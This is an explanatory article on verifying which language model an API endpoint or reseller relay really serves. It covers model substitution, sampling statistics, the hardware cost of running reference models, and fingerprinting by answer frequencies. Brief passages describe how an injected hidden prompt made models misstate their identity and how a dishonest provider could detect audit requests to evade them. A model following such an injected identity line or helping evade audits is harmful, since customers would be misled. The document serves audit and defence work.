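# Verifying AI model outputs with small surrogate models and simple statistics

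## What is being checked, and by whom

Verifying an AI model's output means checking, without access to the provider's systems, whether the text came from the model the provider named. This check is needed because most people who use large language models don't run them themselves. They send a request to an endpoint, an address where a provider answers under a model's name, and get back text that doesn't prove which model produced it.

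A customer who wants GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, can buy it through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to models run by others. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested one such relay, which charged 1.09 times OpenAI's own price. Its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download for free. The customer would have had trouble noticing, because the two models score similarly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 42.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.6 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Their scores differ widely only on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini 14.4 percent. In this example, GPT-4o-mini is the claimed model, and any model that answers in its place is a substitute.

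The labels that come with the text are little help in identifying the model that wrote it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a relay decrypts each request before forwarding it, so its operator can choose another model, add instructions or edit the reply. The operator also controls the model name and usage figures that the customer sees. Asking the model what it is is also unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put one hidden line before the conversation telling three other companies' models that they were LLaMA, and the models mostly identified themselves that way.

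*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 servers that give users in China access to American models. The operators pool accounts they hold with the developers and hand out their own keys, so a developer sees only the relay. In June, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays pass off low-end models as high-end ones, according to the news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026).

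### Identity, integrity and correctness

People use "verification" to mean checking three different things. Identity is which model answered. Integrity is whether the computation ran as promised, with the full prompt, the agreed settings and no shortcuts. Correctness is whether the answer is right.

One case in *Real Money, Fake Models* shows that an endpoint can pass an identity check and still give much worse answers than the original. The researchers bought Gemini-2.5-flash, a Google model, from three relays, and all three endpoints passed the check. Yet on a set of medical exam questions, the relays scored about 37 percent, while Google's own endpoint scored 83.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the relays served the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money, which would be a failure of integrity rather than identity. Google's endpoint still got about one question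 in six wrong, and no check on identity or integrity would have caught those errors.

Most of the methods described below check which model produced an output. They also use graded answers, mainly as a clue to the model's identity.

### Why an honest model answers differently each time

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

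P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a model, asked to name a colour in one word, gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, "green" 0.3 and "red" 0.1. Two requests then return the same word with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Even when both requests go to the same model, the one-word answers differ more than half the time, and a long answer will almost never repeat word for word. An auditor therefore learns very little from comparing two replies, but can compare how often each answer comes up.

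Two things shift these frequencies without any change of model. One is temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three colours get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they get 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token, although small rounding differences on a busy server can still change which token that is when two are nearly tied.

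The other is the system prompt, a block of instructions that an operator places before the user's message and that the user usually doesn't see. Since it is part of x, changing it changes the whole distribution, and the effect can be large. In an early pilot by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 6 out of 40 with an explicit instruction about refusing and 20 out of 40 without it, though they caution that the pilot did not isolate the cause. Relays may well add such text. Two relays reported 4,416 tokens for a request that OpenAI's own endpoint counted as 36, which could mean that they added a long hidden prompt or that they inflated the count.

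### The test and its two errors

Cai and colleagues write the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the claimed model's distribution over responses and Q(y | x) the distribution that the endpoint actually serves. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

H₀: Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x that users might send.

The alternative, H₁, is that P and Q differ for at least some prompts. The auditor sees only samples from Q and needs a reference to stand in for P. A reference is a set of answers or probabilities from a copy of the claimed model that the auditor trusts, often the developer's own endpoint.

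Any such test can flag an honest endpoint or miss one that uses a substitute. Its false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest endpoint, and its power is how often it flags one that uses a substitute. In the colour example, a substitute might say "blue" only 40 percent of the time. If the auditor asks 100 times and flags the endpoint when "blue" comes back 51 times or fewer, the false-alarm rate is about 4 percent and the power about 99 percent. With 20 requests and a cutoff of 7, the false-alarm rate is about 2 percent, but the power drops to 42 percent.

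Providers can also mix. In partial substitution, a fraction π of requests goes to a substitute with distribution S and the rest go to the claimed model, so that

Q = (1 − π)P + πS.

If a quarter of the colour requests go to the substitute, the share of "blue" falls only from 0.60 to 0.55. The 100-request test, which was nearly certain to detect full replacement, then detects this partial substitution about 24 percent of the time.

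The right balance between the two errors depends on the consequences of a flag. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat the false-alarm rate as more important because a false accusation harms an honest provider. The number of tests also matters. *Forty Questions* (2026) scored 96 endpoints. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an audit of that many honest endpoints would flag about five by chance if it didn't correct for multiple tests.

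As written, H₀ is also false for an honest relay that adds a harmless system prompt, since Q then differs from P. Fang and colleagues loosen the hypothesis so that the endpoint passes if its behaviour stays within the variation that the reference shows under different wrappers, temperatures and serving setups. This is a composite null, meaning that it covers the claimed model under any legitimate setting instead of one fixed setting. It protects honest providers but also makes it slightly easier for a dishonest one to pass.

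### What the substitute might be

Some substitutes are much harder to notice than others. A model from another family, trained by another company on different data, is usually the easiest to notice. A smaller sibling or an earlier release of the claimed model is harder. A quantized copy, which is the claimed model with its weights stored in fewer bits to save memory and cost, is the hardest.

Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained to recognise models by their prose were right about 98 percent of the time across families and about 80 percent of the time for a larger and a smaller model in one series. When they used the same method to tell four open models from their quantized copies, training on 10,000 texts from each version, accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, or about chance. This result applies to classifiers that read text, and an auditor has more information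 to work with when a provider returns token probabilities.

The order is only a rule of thumb, and the choice of probes (the questions an auditor sends to test an endpoint) can change it. Wu and colleagues simulated partial substitution with questions they had picked to separate expensive models from cheap ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, replaced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a quarter of the answers, their test flagged every simulated endpoint. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, replaced Astra, the test flagged 4 percent of endpoints at a quarter of the answers, 78 percent at half, and all of them at full replacement. Luna was much easier to detect when it replaced Claude Opus 5, with 54 percent of endpoints flagged at a quarter of the answers. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers had used the same substitute answers to choose the questions.

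Questions about recent events can reveal that an older model is answering. One relay in that study did well on GPT-6 Astra at first. In a second round, it sometimes answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. Part of the traffic appears to have gone to a model with an earlier knowledge cutoff, although the researchers could not identify which one.

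A provider may replace a model without intending to deceive anyone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control alongside misrepresentation as causes of both full and partial replacement. Cai and colleagues add load balancing, where a provider moves requests to a less busy variant. The returned text looks the same whatever the cause.

### Who does the checking

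Customers have the least information. They see the text, the reported token count, the bill and sometimes token probabilities. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, Together.ai returned them for only one, and Anthropic returned none. A customer can buy access to the claimed model from its developer and use it as a reference, but only if the developer sells to the customer's country, and many people use relays because it doesn't.

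Researchers mostly use the same public interfaces but have more time and money. They can send thousands of probes, collect references for dozens of models, and set up endpoints whose true model they know to measure how often a method is wrong. If the claimed model's weights are public and they have the hardware, they can run the model themselves.

A regulator may have the power to demand access, and often wants to check whether the model now serving the public is the same one that passed a safety evaluation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the evaluation and the deployment inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can attest to the code and weights they ran. They write about treaties between states but note that many of the mechanisms would also work for domestic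 regulation. They also argue that physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready.

The verifier in a proposed international agreement would have the most access and face the most determined opponent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes two jobs for this verifier when checking declared computing. It would confirm that models and their outputs were generated as claimed, which covers both identity and integrity, and it would confirm the results of evaluations. Its evidence could come from security features in AI chips, taps on the network between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The chip features and network taps still need a lot of research before they would work against a state trying to evade them.

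### What audits of relays have found

Researchers with ordinary customer access carried out all four of the recent audits below. Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind published papers for unofficial endpoints sold under official model names. They found 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that sends a set list of questions and compares the answers with stored fingerprints, which are records of how known models answer. Eleven endpoints (45.83 percent) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from its fingerprint.

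On endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutes, so random error alone would not produce eleven flags. But on a relay, a hidden prompt could raise the false-alarm rate above 3 percent. The researchers also ran Model Equality Testing, a comparison of response distributions that Gao and colleagues used in 2024 to audit endpoints for Llama models. It missed 19 percent of substitutes.

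LLMmap's identification of a substitute model deserves less trust than its finding that an endpoint doesn't match the claimed model. Endpoints sold as GPT-5 at two services matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. A model that small should have done far worse. Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a more expensive or newer model from the same family as the claimed one, which a relay trying to save money would have no reason to use. The safer reading is that the eleven endpoints did not behave like the models they were sold as. Zhang and colleagues say that their phrase "deceptive model claim" does not establish the operator's intent.

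In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Internet Measurement Conference, 2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which offer many developers' models through one account. They sent each model 55 questions five times and used classifiers trained on official answers to count how many of the 275 responses looked like the claimed model's. For GPT-5, the official endpoint scored 97 percent, while the nine gateways that sold the model scored between 13 and 97 percent, with three below 50 percent. One gateway's score of 48 percent might mean that half the requests went to another model, or that one altered prompt changed the style of every answer. The classifier cannot distinguish between these. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their reported usage implied, one overcharged by 7.6 percent, and another overcharged by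 62.8 percent.

The most recent of these studies, by Wu and colleagues, is from November 2026 and covers current models. They compared 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official endpoints and flagged 7 of the 10 that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. They retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, and seven had gained or lost a flag. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, most of them selling premium proprietary models.

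These rates can't be combined into an estimate for the market because none of the samples is random and each study uses its own rule for what counts as a flag. The findings on price also differ. Wu and colleagues found a difference between price groups that could be due to chance (p = 0.07), while Zhang and colleagues found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy.

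## Working out what an auditor can run

An auditor who can run the claimed model can calculate the probability of every token in an answer. Otherwise, the auditor has to compare the answer with text from a trusted endpoint or use a smaller model as a stand-in. What an auditor can run depends on whether the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, also called parameters) and whether they fit on hardware the auditor can afford.

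### Memory

The weights normally have to be in memory before the model can process any text. The space they take is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Many developers publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. At that precision, Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, needs 54 GB. That fits in the 80 GB of memory on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each needs 500 GB.

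These figures leave out working memory. As a model reads a text, the software stores intermediate results for every token to use when processing later ones. This store grows with the length of the text and the number of texts in progress. An auditor who checks short answers one at a time needs little of it. Even the full list of probabilities for each of 400 tokens takes only about 256 MB, assuming a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and 4 bytes per number. A provider that serves hundreds of long conversations at once needs far more memory, so hardware requirements written for providers tend to overstate what an auditor needs.

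An auditor can shrink the 405-billion-parameter model from 810 GB to about 203 GB by quantizing it to 4 bits, but the copy's probabilities differ slightly from the original's. The copy may still be good enough to show that a different or much smaller model is answering. It is a poor reference for deciding whether the provider has quantized the model, because it is itself quantized.

### Computation

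Scoring a text means feeding a finished text to a model and reading off the probability that the model gives each token. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, and Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion. Suppose an auditor has collected 200 responses of 400 tokens each, or 80,000 tokens. Scoring them takes 2 × 27 billion × 80,000, or about 4.3 quadrillion operations. Each prompt token takes as many operations as a response token, so long prompts can double the total.

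An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic would take 4.4 seconds at full speed. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) reports about eight minutes on one GPU for 200 responses of up to 400 tokens. Its software handles one response at a time, uses slower routines that give identical results on every run, and repeats part of the calculation for 151 temperatures, which probably explains most of the difference. An auditor should therefore treat the formula's result as a lower limit and plan for a run that takes minutes.

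Scoring is faster than generating because the whole text already exists. A model generates a response one token at a time, and the GPU reads all the active weights from memory for each token. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so reading 54 GB takes 16 milliseconds and generating a 400-token response takes at least 6.4 seconds. Generating 200 of these responses one after another takes over 21 minutes. To score a response, the GPU reads the weights once and processes all 400 tokens together, which takes a few hundredths of a second at full speed.

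A server can close most of this gap by generating many responses at once, since they share each reading of the weights, but it then needs working memory for all of them. The difference matters when an auditor chooses a method, because some methods need only a score for each response the endpoint returned, while others need a large set of fresh reference responses for every prompt. One method that TokenRhythm tested for comparison used 100 per prompt.

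### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the model's public description, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active.

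This saves a lot of computation. Scoring the same 80,000 tokens with Kimi K3 takes about 16.6 quadrillion operations, roughly four times as many as with Qwen3.8-27B and a quarter as many as with Llama 3.1 405B. It doesn't save memory, because the next token may go to different experts, so the server has to keep all of them in memory. The weights take up 1.56 TB, according to the GPU cloud vendor Yotta Labs (2026). That is 29 times what Qwen3.8-27B needs.

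An auditor who only wants to score text can work within the memory limit if a slower check is acceptable. Kimi K3 is a stack of 93 layers of about 17 GB each. In principle, one GPU can load a layer from disk, pass all 80,000 tokens through it, discard it and load the next. At 5 GB per second, reading the whole model takes a little over five minutes. Generating text this way would be impractical because the GPU would have to reread the whole model for every new token, so 400 tokens would take about 35 hours. The auditor also needs software that implements the model's architecture exactly, because any mistake would change the probabilities.

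### Current open-weight models and rental prices

Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model to date when Moonshot released it. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights and published them in that form, so an auditor can't shrink it by converting it to 4 bits. The memory rule gives 1.4 TB, but the actual size is 1.56 TB. About 90 GB of the difference comes from the number format, which adds a shared 8-bit scale factor for every 32 weights. The rest probably comes from parts of the network that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

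One server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs should be enough for an audit. Each B300 has 288 GB of memory, so eight hold 2.3 TB, and the Hugging Face page lists a Dell server with these GPUs as compatible. Yotta Labs instead advises using several linked servers with about 2 TB of memory or more, because the weights alone fill eight 192 GB GPUs.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller, with 1.65 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, in the August 2026 release (NVIDIA, 2026). The experts use 4-bit weights and most other parameters use 8-bit ones (*DeepSeek V4 Pro*), so the weights need at least 825 GB. In its April card, DeepSeek gave 1.6 trillion parameters for an earlier preview. A provider could honestly sell either version as "DeepSeek V4 Pro", so an auditor has to find out which one the endpoint serves before downloading a reference.

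The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median rental prices for November 2026. An H100 costs $3.92 per hour, an H200 (141 GB) $4.61 and a B300 $9.32. An RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB, costs $0.48. The table below applies these prices to the smallest of these setups that holds each model.

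| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Memory for weights | Operations to score 80,000 tokens | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion / 27 billion | 54 GB | 4.3 quadrillion | 1 × H100 | $4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion / 405 billion | 810 GB | 65 quadrillion | 8 × H200 | $37 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion / 49 billion | 500 GB at 4 bits | 7.8 quadrillion | 8 × H100 | $31 |
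| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 1.65 trillion / 49 billion | at least 825 GB | 7.8 quadrillion | 8 × H200 | $37 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 16.6 quadrillion | 8 × B300 | $75 |

Prices vary a lot, with H200 listings in Sarı's index ranging from $2.09 to $13.78 per hour. Advertised rates can also be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of H100 transactions was at $2.74 per hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newest chips can cost more than the table suggests. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per hour on November 28, which would raise the cost of running Kimi K3 to $87 per hour. B300s are also hard to find. Only 10 percent of B300 listings in Sarı's index were marked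 as available, compared with 30 percent of H100 listings.

For the largest models, most of the rental time is spent on setup. Downloading Kimi K3 over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 21 minutes, and then the server has to load it. Two hours of rent, or about $150, is a reasonable budget for one audit if nothing goes wrong. Buying the hardware makes sense only for an auditor who runs checks almost constantly. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s, and even the lower figure would pay for about a year of continuous rental.

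### Closed models

None of this helps with Claude or the commercial GPT models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts open models with these, which customers can reach only by sending requests to an endpoint through an API. OpenAI has published weights for a separate series called gpt-oss, but not for the GPT models it sells. An outsider cannot run a closed model at any budget because there are no weights to download, so the only reference is the developer's own endpoint.

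This affects many of the models that people most want to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

An auditor can check a relay by comparing its answers with those from the developer's own endpoint. Checking the developer requires answers saved from an earlier date, because a developer that quietly switched to a cheaper model would change the endpoint's answers too. The saved answers can only show that something has changed since that date.

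If the claimed model is closed or too large to run, an auditor can score the text with a surrogate model, usually a smaller one. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB of memory at 16 bits and fits on the $0.48 consumer card. Its probabilities differ from the claimed model's, so they are weaker evidence of which model wrote the text.

### Levels of access

An auditor's options also depend on what the endpoint returns and on how much the provider is willing to help.

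At the lowest level, the auditor gets only text, which is enough to compare answers from a suspect endpoint with answers from a trusted one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this by counting short answers, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048 for 250 requests.

Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it chose and sometimes to the most likely alternatives. These can save an auditor many requests. In the earlier example, where a model says "blue" 60 percent of the time, an auditor with 100 text replies could estimate that share only to within about 10 percentage points. One reply with log-probabilities gives the share directly, along with the shares for "green" and "red".

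It is hard to say how many providers still return log-probabilities. In the March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues, seven of 11 providers returned them for at least the chosen token. Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock returned none. By October 2026, *API-TAIL* was treating commercial endpoints in general as returning only text. Availability can also differ between models from the same company, so the safest approach is to request log-probabilities once from the endpoint, for the exact model in question, before choosing a method that depends on them.

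Providers also have reasons to withhold this information. Cai and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed models' full output probabilities using a setting that raises or lowers the chance of a chosen token. Several large providers then removed or restricted the feature. Even when an endpoint returns log-probabilities, they come from the provider being audited. If a dishonest provider recognises an audit request, it can run that request on the claimed model and return genuine values while serving a substitute to everyone else.

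An auditor who has the weights can calculate the probabilities independently, and for the whole vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens. When TokenRhythm limited its calculation to the 20 most likely tokens, the test's power on long responses fell by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are harder to score, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning. Kimi K3 always reasons first, and its own endpoint returns the reasoning text, so an auditor can score the reasoning and the answer. If an endpoint hides the reasoning, the auditor can't reproduce the probabilities of the answer. Reasoning also adds computation, because the auditor has more text to score. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each 400-token answer, there is 13.5 times as much text as in the answer alone.

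An auditor has the most access when the provider cooperates. The provider could run the model in a trusted execution environment, or share the random seeds it used so that the auditor can repeat the same draws. It could also supply a cryptographic proof of the computation, though Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still take a great deal of computing power for large models.

### Choosing a method

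The table below shows which method suits each level of access and budget. The costs are for one audit and exclude staff time and one-off work, such as collecting a reference or deciding how unusual a result must be to get flagged. The figure for longer responses comes from *API-TAIL*, whose main set of 143,955 responses cost $29.92 in API charges. Most of those came from small, cheap models, so the same number from a premium closed model could cost far more. The figure for log-probabilities applies only if the provider doesn't charge extra for them. If an auditor can use several methods, running the claimed model is usually the strongest option that doesn't need the provider's help, and counting short answers is cheap enough to do first.

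| Access | Hardware | Method | Cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, plus a trusted endpoint | None | Count short answers | $0.003 to $0.048 for 250 requests |
| Text, plus a trusted endpoint | None | Compare longer responses | About $0.21 per 1,000 responses from small models |
| Text, plus trusted answers from a model the auditor can't run | One consumer GPU | Score responses with a 7-billion-parameter surrogate | $0.48 for an hour |
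| Text, with questions that a smaller model can mark | One H100 | Grade answers with a weaker judge | $3.92 for an hour |
| Log-probabilities from the suspect and a trusted endpoint | None | Compare token probabilities | About $0.05 for 250 short requests |
| Public weights, up to about 35 billion parameters | One H100 | Run the claimed model on a sample | Under $0.70 for 200 responses |
| Public weights, trillions of parameters | Eight B300s | Run the claimed model on a sample | About $150 for two hours with Kimi K3 |
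| Public weights and seeds from the provider | One H100 | Repeat the provider's draws on a sample | About $0.50 for 200 responses from a 27-billion-parameter model |

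## Identifying a model by counting short answers

An auditor asks the suspect endpoint and a trusted one the same simple question many times, then compares how often each short answer appears. When a question has no right answer, models tend strongly toward certain answers. These tendencies differ enough that the auditor can distinguish many models by the counts alone, without a local model.

### Why models have favourite answers

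Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked four models 30 times each for a random number from 1 to 100. A fair draw would return each number about once in a hundred requests, but Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

Models also favor certain answers when asked to flip a coin or pick a letter. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that chose heads in 85 percent of 200 coin flips and G in 47 percent of requests for a random letter. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, its usual number, it picked 37 about half the time.

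In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) traced much of this to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Ansari calculated each number's probability directly, which avoids sampling error, for 18 series of open-weight models. In all 15 series with usable versions from before and after tuning, the tuned version chose less evenly. For a small Gemma 3 model from Google choosing a number from 1 to 30, making the choice even would have required moving 13.5 percent of the probability to other numbers before tuning and 96.6 percent after it. The tuned model put practically all of its probability on 17.

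Tuning made the models alike in some ways, such as avoiding round numbers, but they differed in which number they picked most often. For ranges above 10, no single number was the most frequent pick in more than 42 percent of the tuned setups that Ansari tested. An auditor can use these differences to tell models apart.

The habits are also fairly stable. Ansari ran many of the models on two computers with different hardware and number formats, and a model's most common number was the same in 96.2 percent of comparisons. In *Forty Questions*, Tapan Parikh asked 14 models the same questions, which call for one-word answers, again weeks to three months after the first round. Their most common answers matched on 89 percent of questions.

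A model and its successor can favor the same answers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o-mini both preferred 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. This makes it harder to tell a model from its successor, which is one reason to ask several different questions.

### Five questions, fifty answers each

In October 2026, Miao and colleagues published a procedure called distributional fingerprint auditing. It uses five probes, three in English and two in Chinese, that ask for a choice from a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The procedure has four steps:

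1. The auditor sends each probe 1,000 times to a trusted endpoint for the claimed model and counts the answers. The temperature is 1, and reasoning is off or at its lowest setting. Malformed and out-of-range replies go into a category of their own, since a failure to follow instructions is also a habit. The auditor stores these counts and can reuse them.
2. The auditor sends each probe 50 times to the suspect endpoint with the same settings, 250 requests in all, and sorts the replies by the same rules.
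3. For each probe, the auditor compares the two sets of counts with Pearson's chi-squared test. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both endpoints had the same habits.
4. The auditor combines the five p-values into one and flags the endpoint if the result is 0.05 or lower.

Pearson's test compares each observed count with the count to expect if both endpoints shared one distribution:

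χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose a probe has two possible answers, A and B. The reference gave A 700 times and B 300 times, while the suspect gave each 25 times. Together they gave A in 725 of 1,050 replies, or 69 percent, so the expected counts are as follows:

| | Observed A | Expected A | Observed B | Expected B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 700 | 690.5 | 300 | 309.5 |
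| Suspect | 25 | 34.5 | 25 | 15.5 |

Every observed count is about 9.52 away from the expected one, so

χ² = 9.52² × (1/690.5 + 1/309.5 + 1/34.5 + 1/15.5) ≈ 8.9.

The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the number of answer categories minus one. With one degree of freedom, a χ² of 8.9 gives a p-value of about 0.003.

The p-value is approximate, and the approximation is poor when expected counts are very small. If the reference gives an answer 1 percent of the time, the expected count for that answer among 50 suspect replies is about 0.5. An auditor can merge such rare answers into one category, but should decide which to merge using only the reference counts, before seeing the suspect's counts.

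The auditor now has five p-values and needs one decision. Flagging the endpoint whenever any of them fell below 0.05 would wrongly flag about 23 percent of honest endpoints, because each probe gives chance another opportunity. Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test instead. It converts each p-value to a score, averages the scores and converts the average back:

T = average of tan[π(½ − p)]

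combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, and a very small one adds a lot. In the example, the first probe's score is about 112. If the other four probes all have p = 0.5, T is about 22.5 and the combined p-value is about 0.014, low enough to flag the endpoint. Fisher's method, a common alternative that sums the logarithms of the p-values, gives about 0.07 for the same five p-values and would not flag it. The Cauchy method suits this problem because some probes may not distinguish a particular pair of models. It also remains accurate for small p-values when the probes' results are related, which may happen if the requests reach the same server.

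The researchers raise any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, so the combined result can't go lower than that. They also assign a p-value of 1 to a probe when both endpoints gave the same single answer every time. Applied as written, the formula turns a p-value of 1 into minus infinity, which cancels the evidence from every other probe, so it is safer to leave such a probe out.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from 10 families, substituting each one for each of the others. They ran 1,000 audits for each of the 240 pairs. When the endpoint served the model it claimed to serve, the average p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.63, close to the 0.5 that a well-calibrated test should give. For most substitutions, the average was between 0.0001 and 0.001.

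The weakest result came when Tencent's Hy3 answered in place of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hy3 costs roughly a tenth as much, so a dishonest provider would have good reason to make this switch. The average p-value was still only about 0.005, which means that at least 90 percent of the audits flagged the endpoint.

Fewer answers are often enough. With 10 answers per probe, the test reached the right decision 97.8 percent of the time when the claimed model was DeepSeek Flash and 91.5 percent when it was GLM-5.3. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, it was nearly always right even with the smallest samples. With 50 answers per probe, accuracy was above 99.5 percent for all four models. These figures mainly reflect the test's power to detect substitutes, because each average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would lower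 the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

Each audit costs 0.3 to 4.8 US cents. The auditor also pays 6 to 96 cents to collect the reference, but only once per version of the model.

### Many questions, one or two answers each

Parikh spreads the requests over many questions instead of repeating a few. The questions come from Parikh's earlier survey of 105 models, *The One-Word Census* (2026), which used prompts such as "Name a color. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each question eight times at temperature 1 with no system prompt.

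Models often agree on these questions. The useful answers are the unusual ones that a model keeps giving, such as "petrichor" where most models say "lavender". *Forty Questions* uses them to work out which of 94 models an endpoint most resembles. The auditor first builds a profile of each model by counting how often it gave each answer to each of 96 questions. A program strips lead-ins such as "Sure, here is one", ignores capital letters, and merges plurals and spelling variants. The auditor then puts some of the questions to the suspect endpoint and calculates a score for every model:

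score = sum over the suspect's answers of log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)].

Here n is how often the model gave that answer in its profile, N is the number of answers it gave to that question, and V is one more than the number of different answers to that question across all the models. The fraction estimates how likely the model is to give the answer, so the model with the highest score is most likely to have given the whole set. The added 0.1 prevents a single odd answer from ruling out a model, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

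For example, on a question with N = 8 and V = 20, model A answered "petrichor" six times and "lavender" twice, while model B answered "lavender" seven times and never answered "petrichor". If the suspect outputs "petrichor", the estimated probabilities are 6.1/10 for A and 0.1/10 for B, which favours A by 61 to 1. If it outputs "lavender", they are 2.1/10 and 7.1/10, which favours B by only 3.4 to 1. One "petrichor" therefore outweighs three "lavender" answers to questions with the same counts.

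Parikh tested the method by building each model's profile from six of its eight answers and treating the other two as the suspect model's answers. Random guessing would pick the right model 1.1 percent of the time.

| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each | Right family, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% |
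| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

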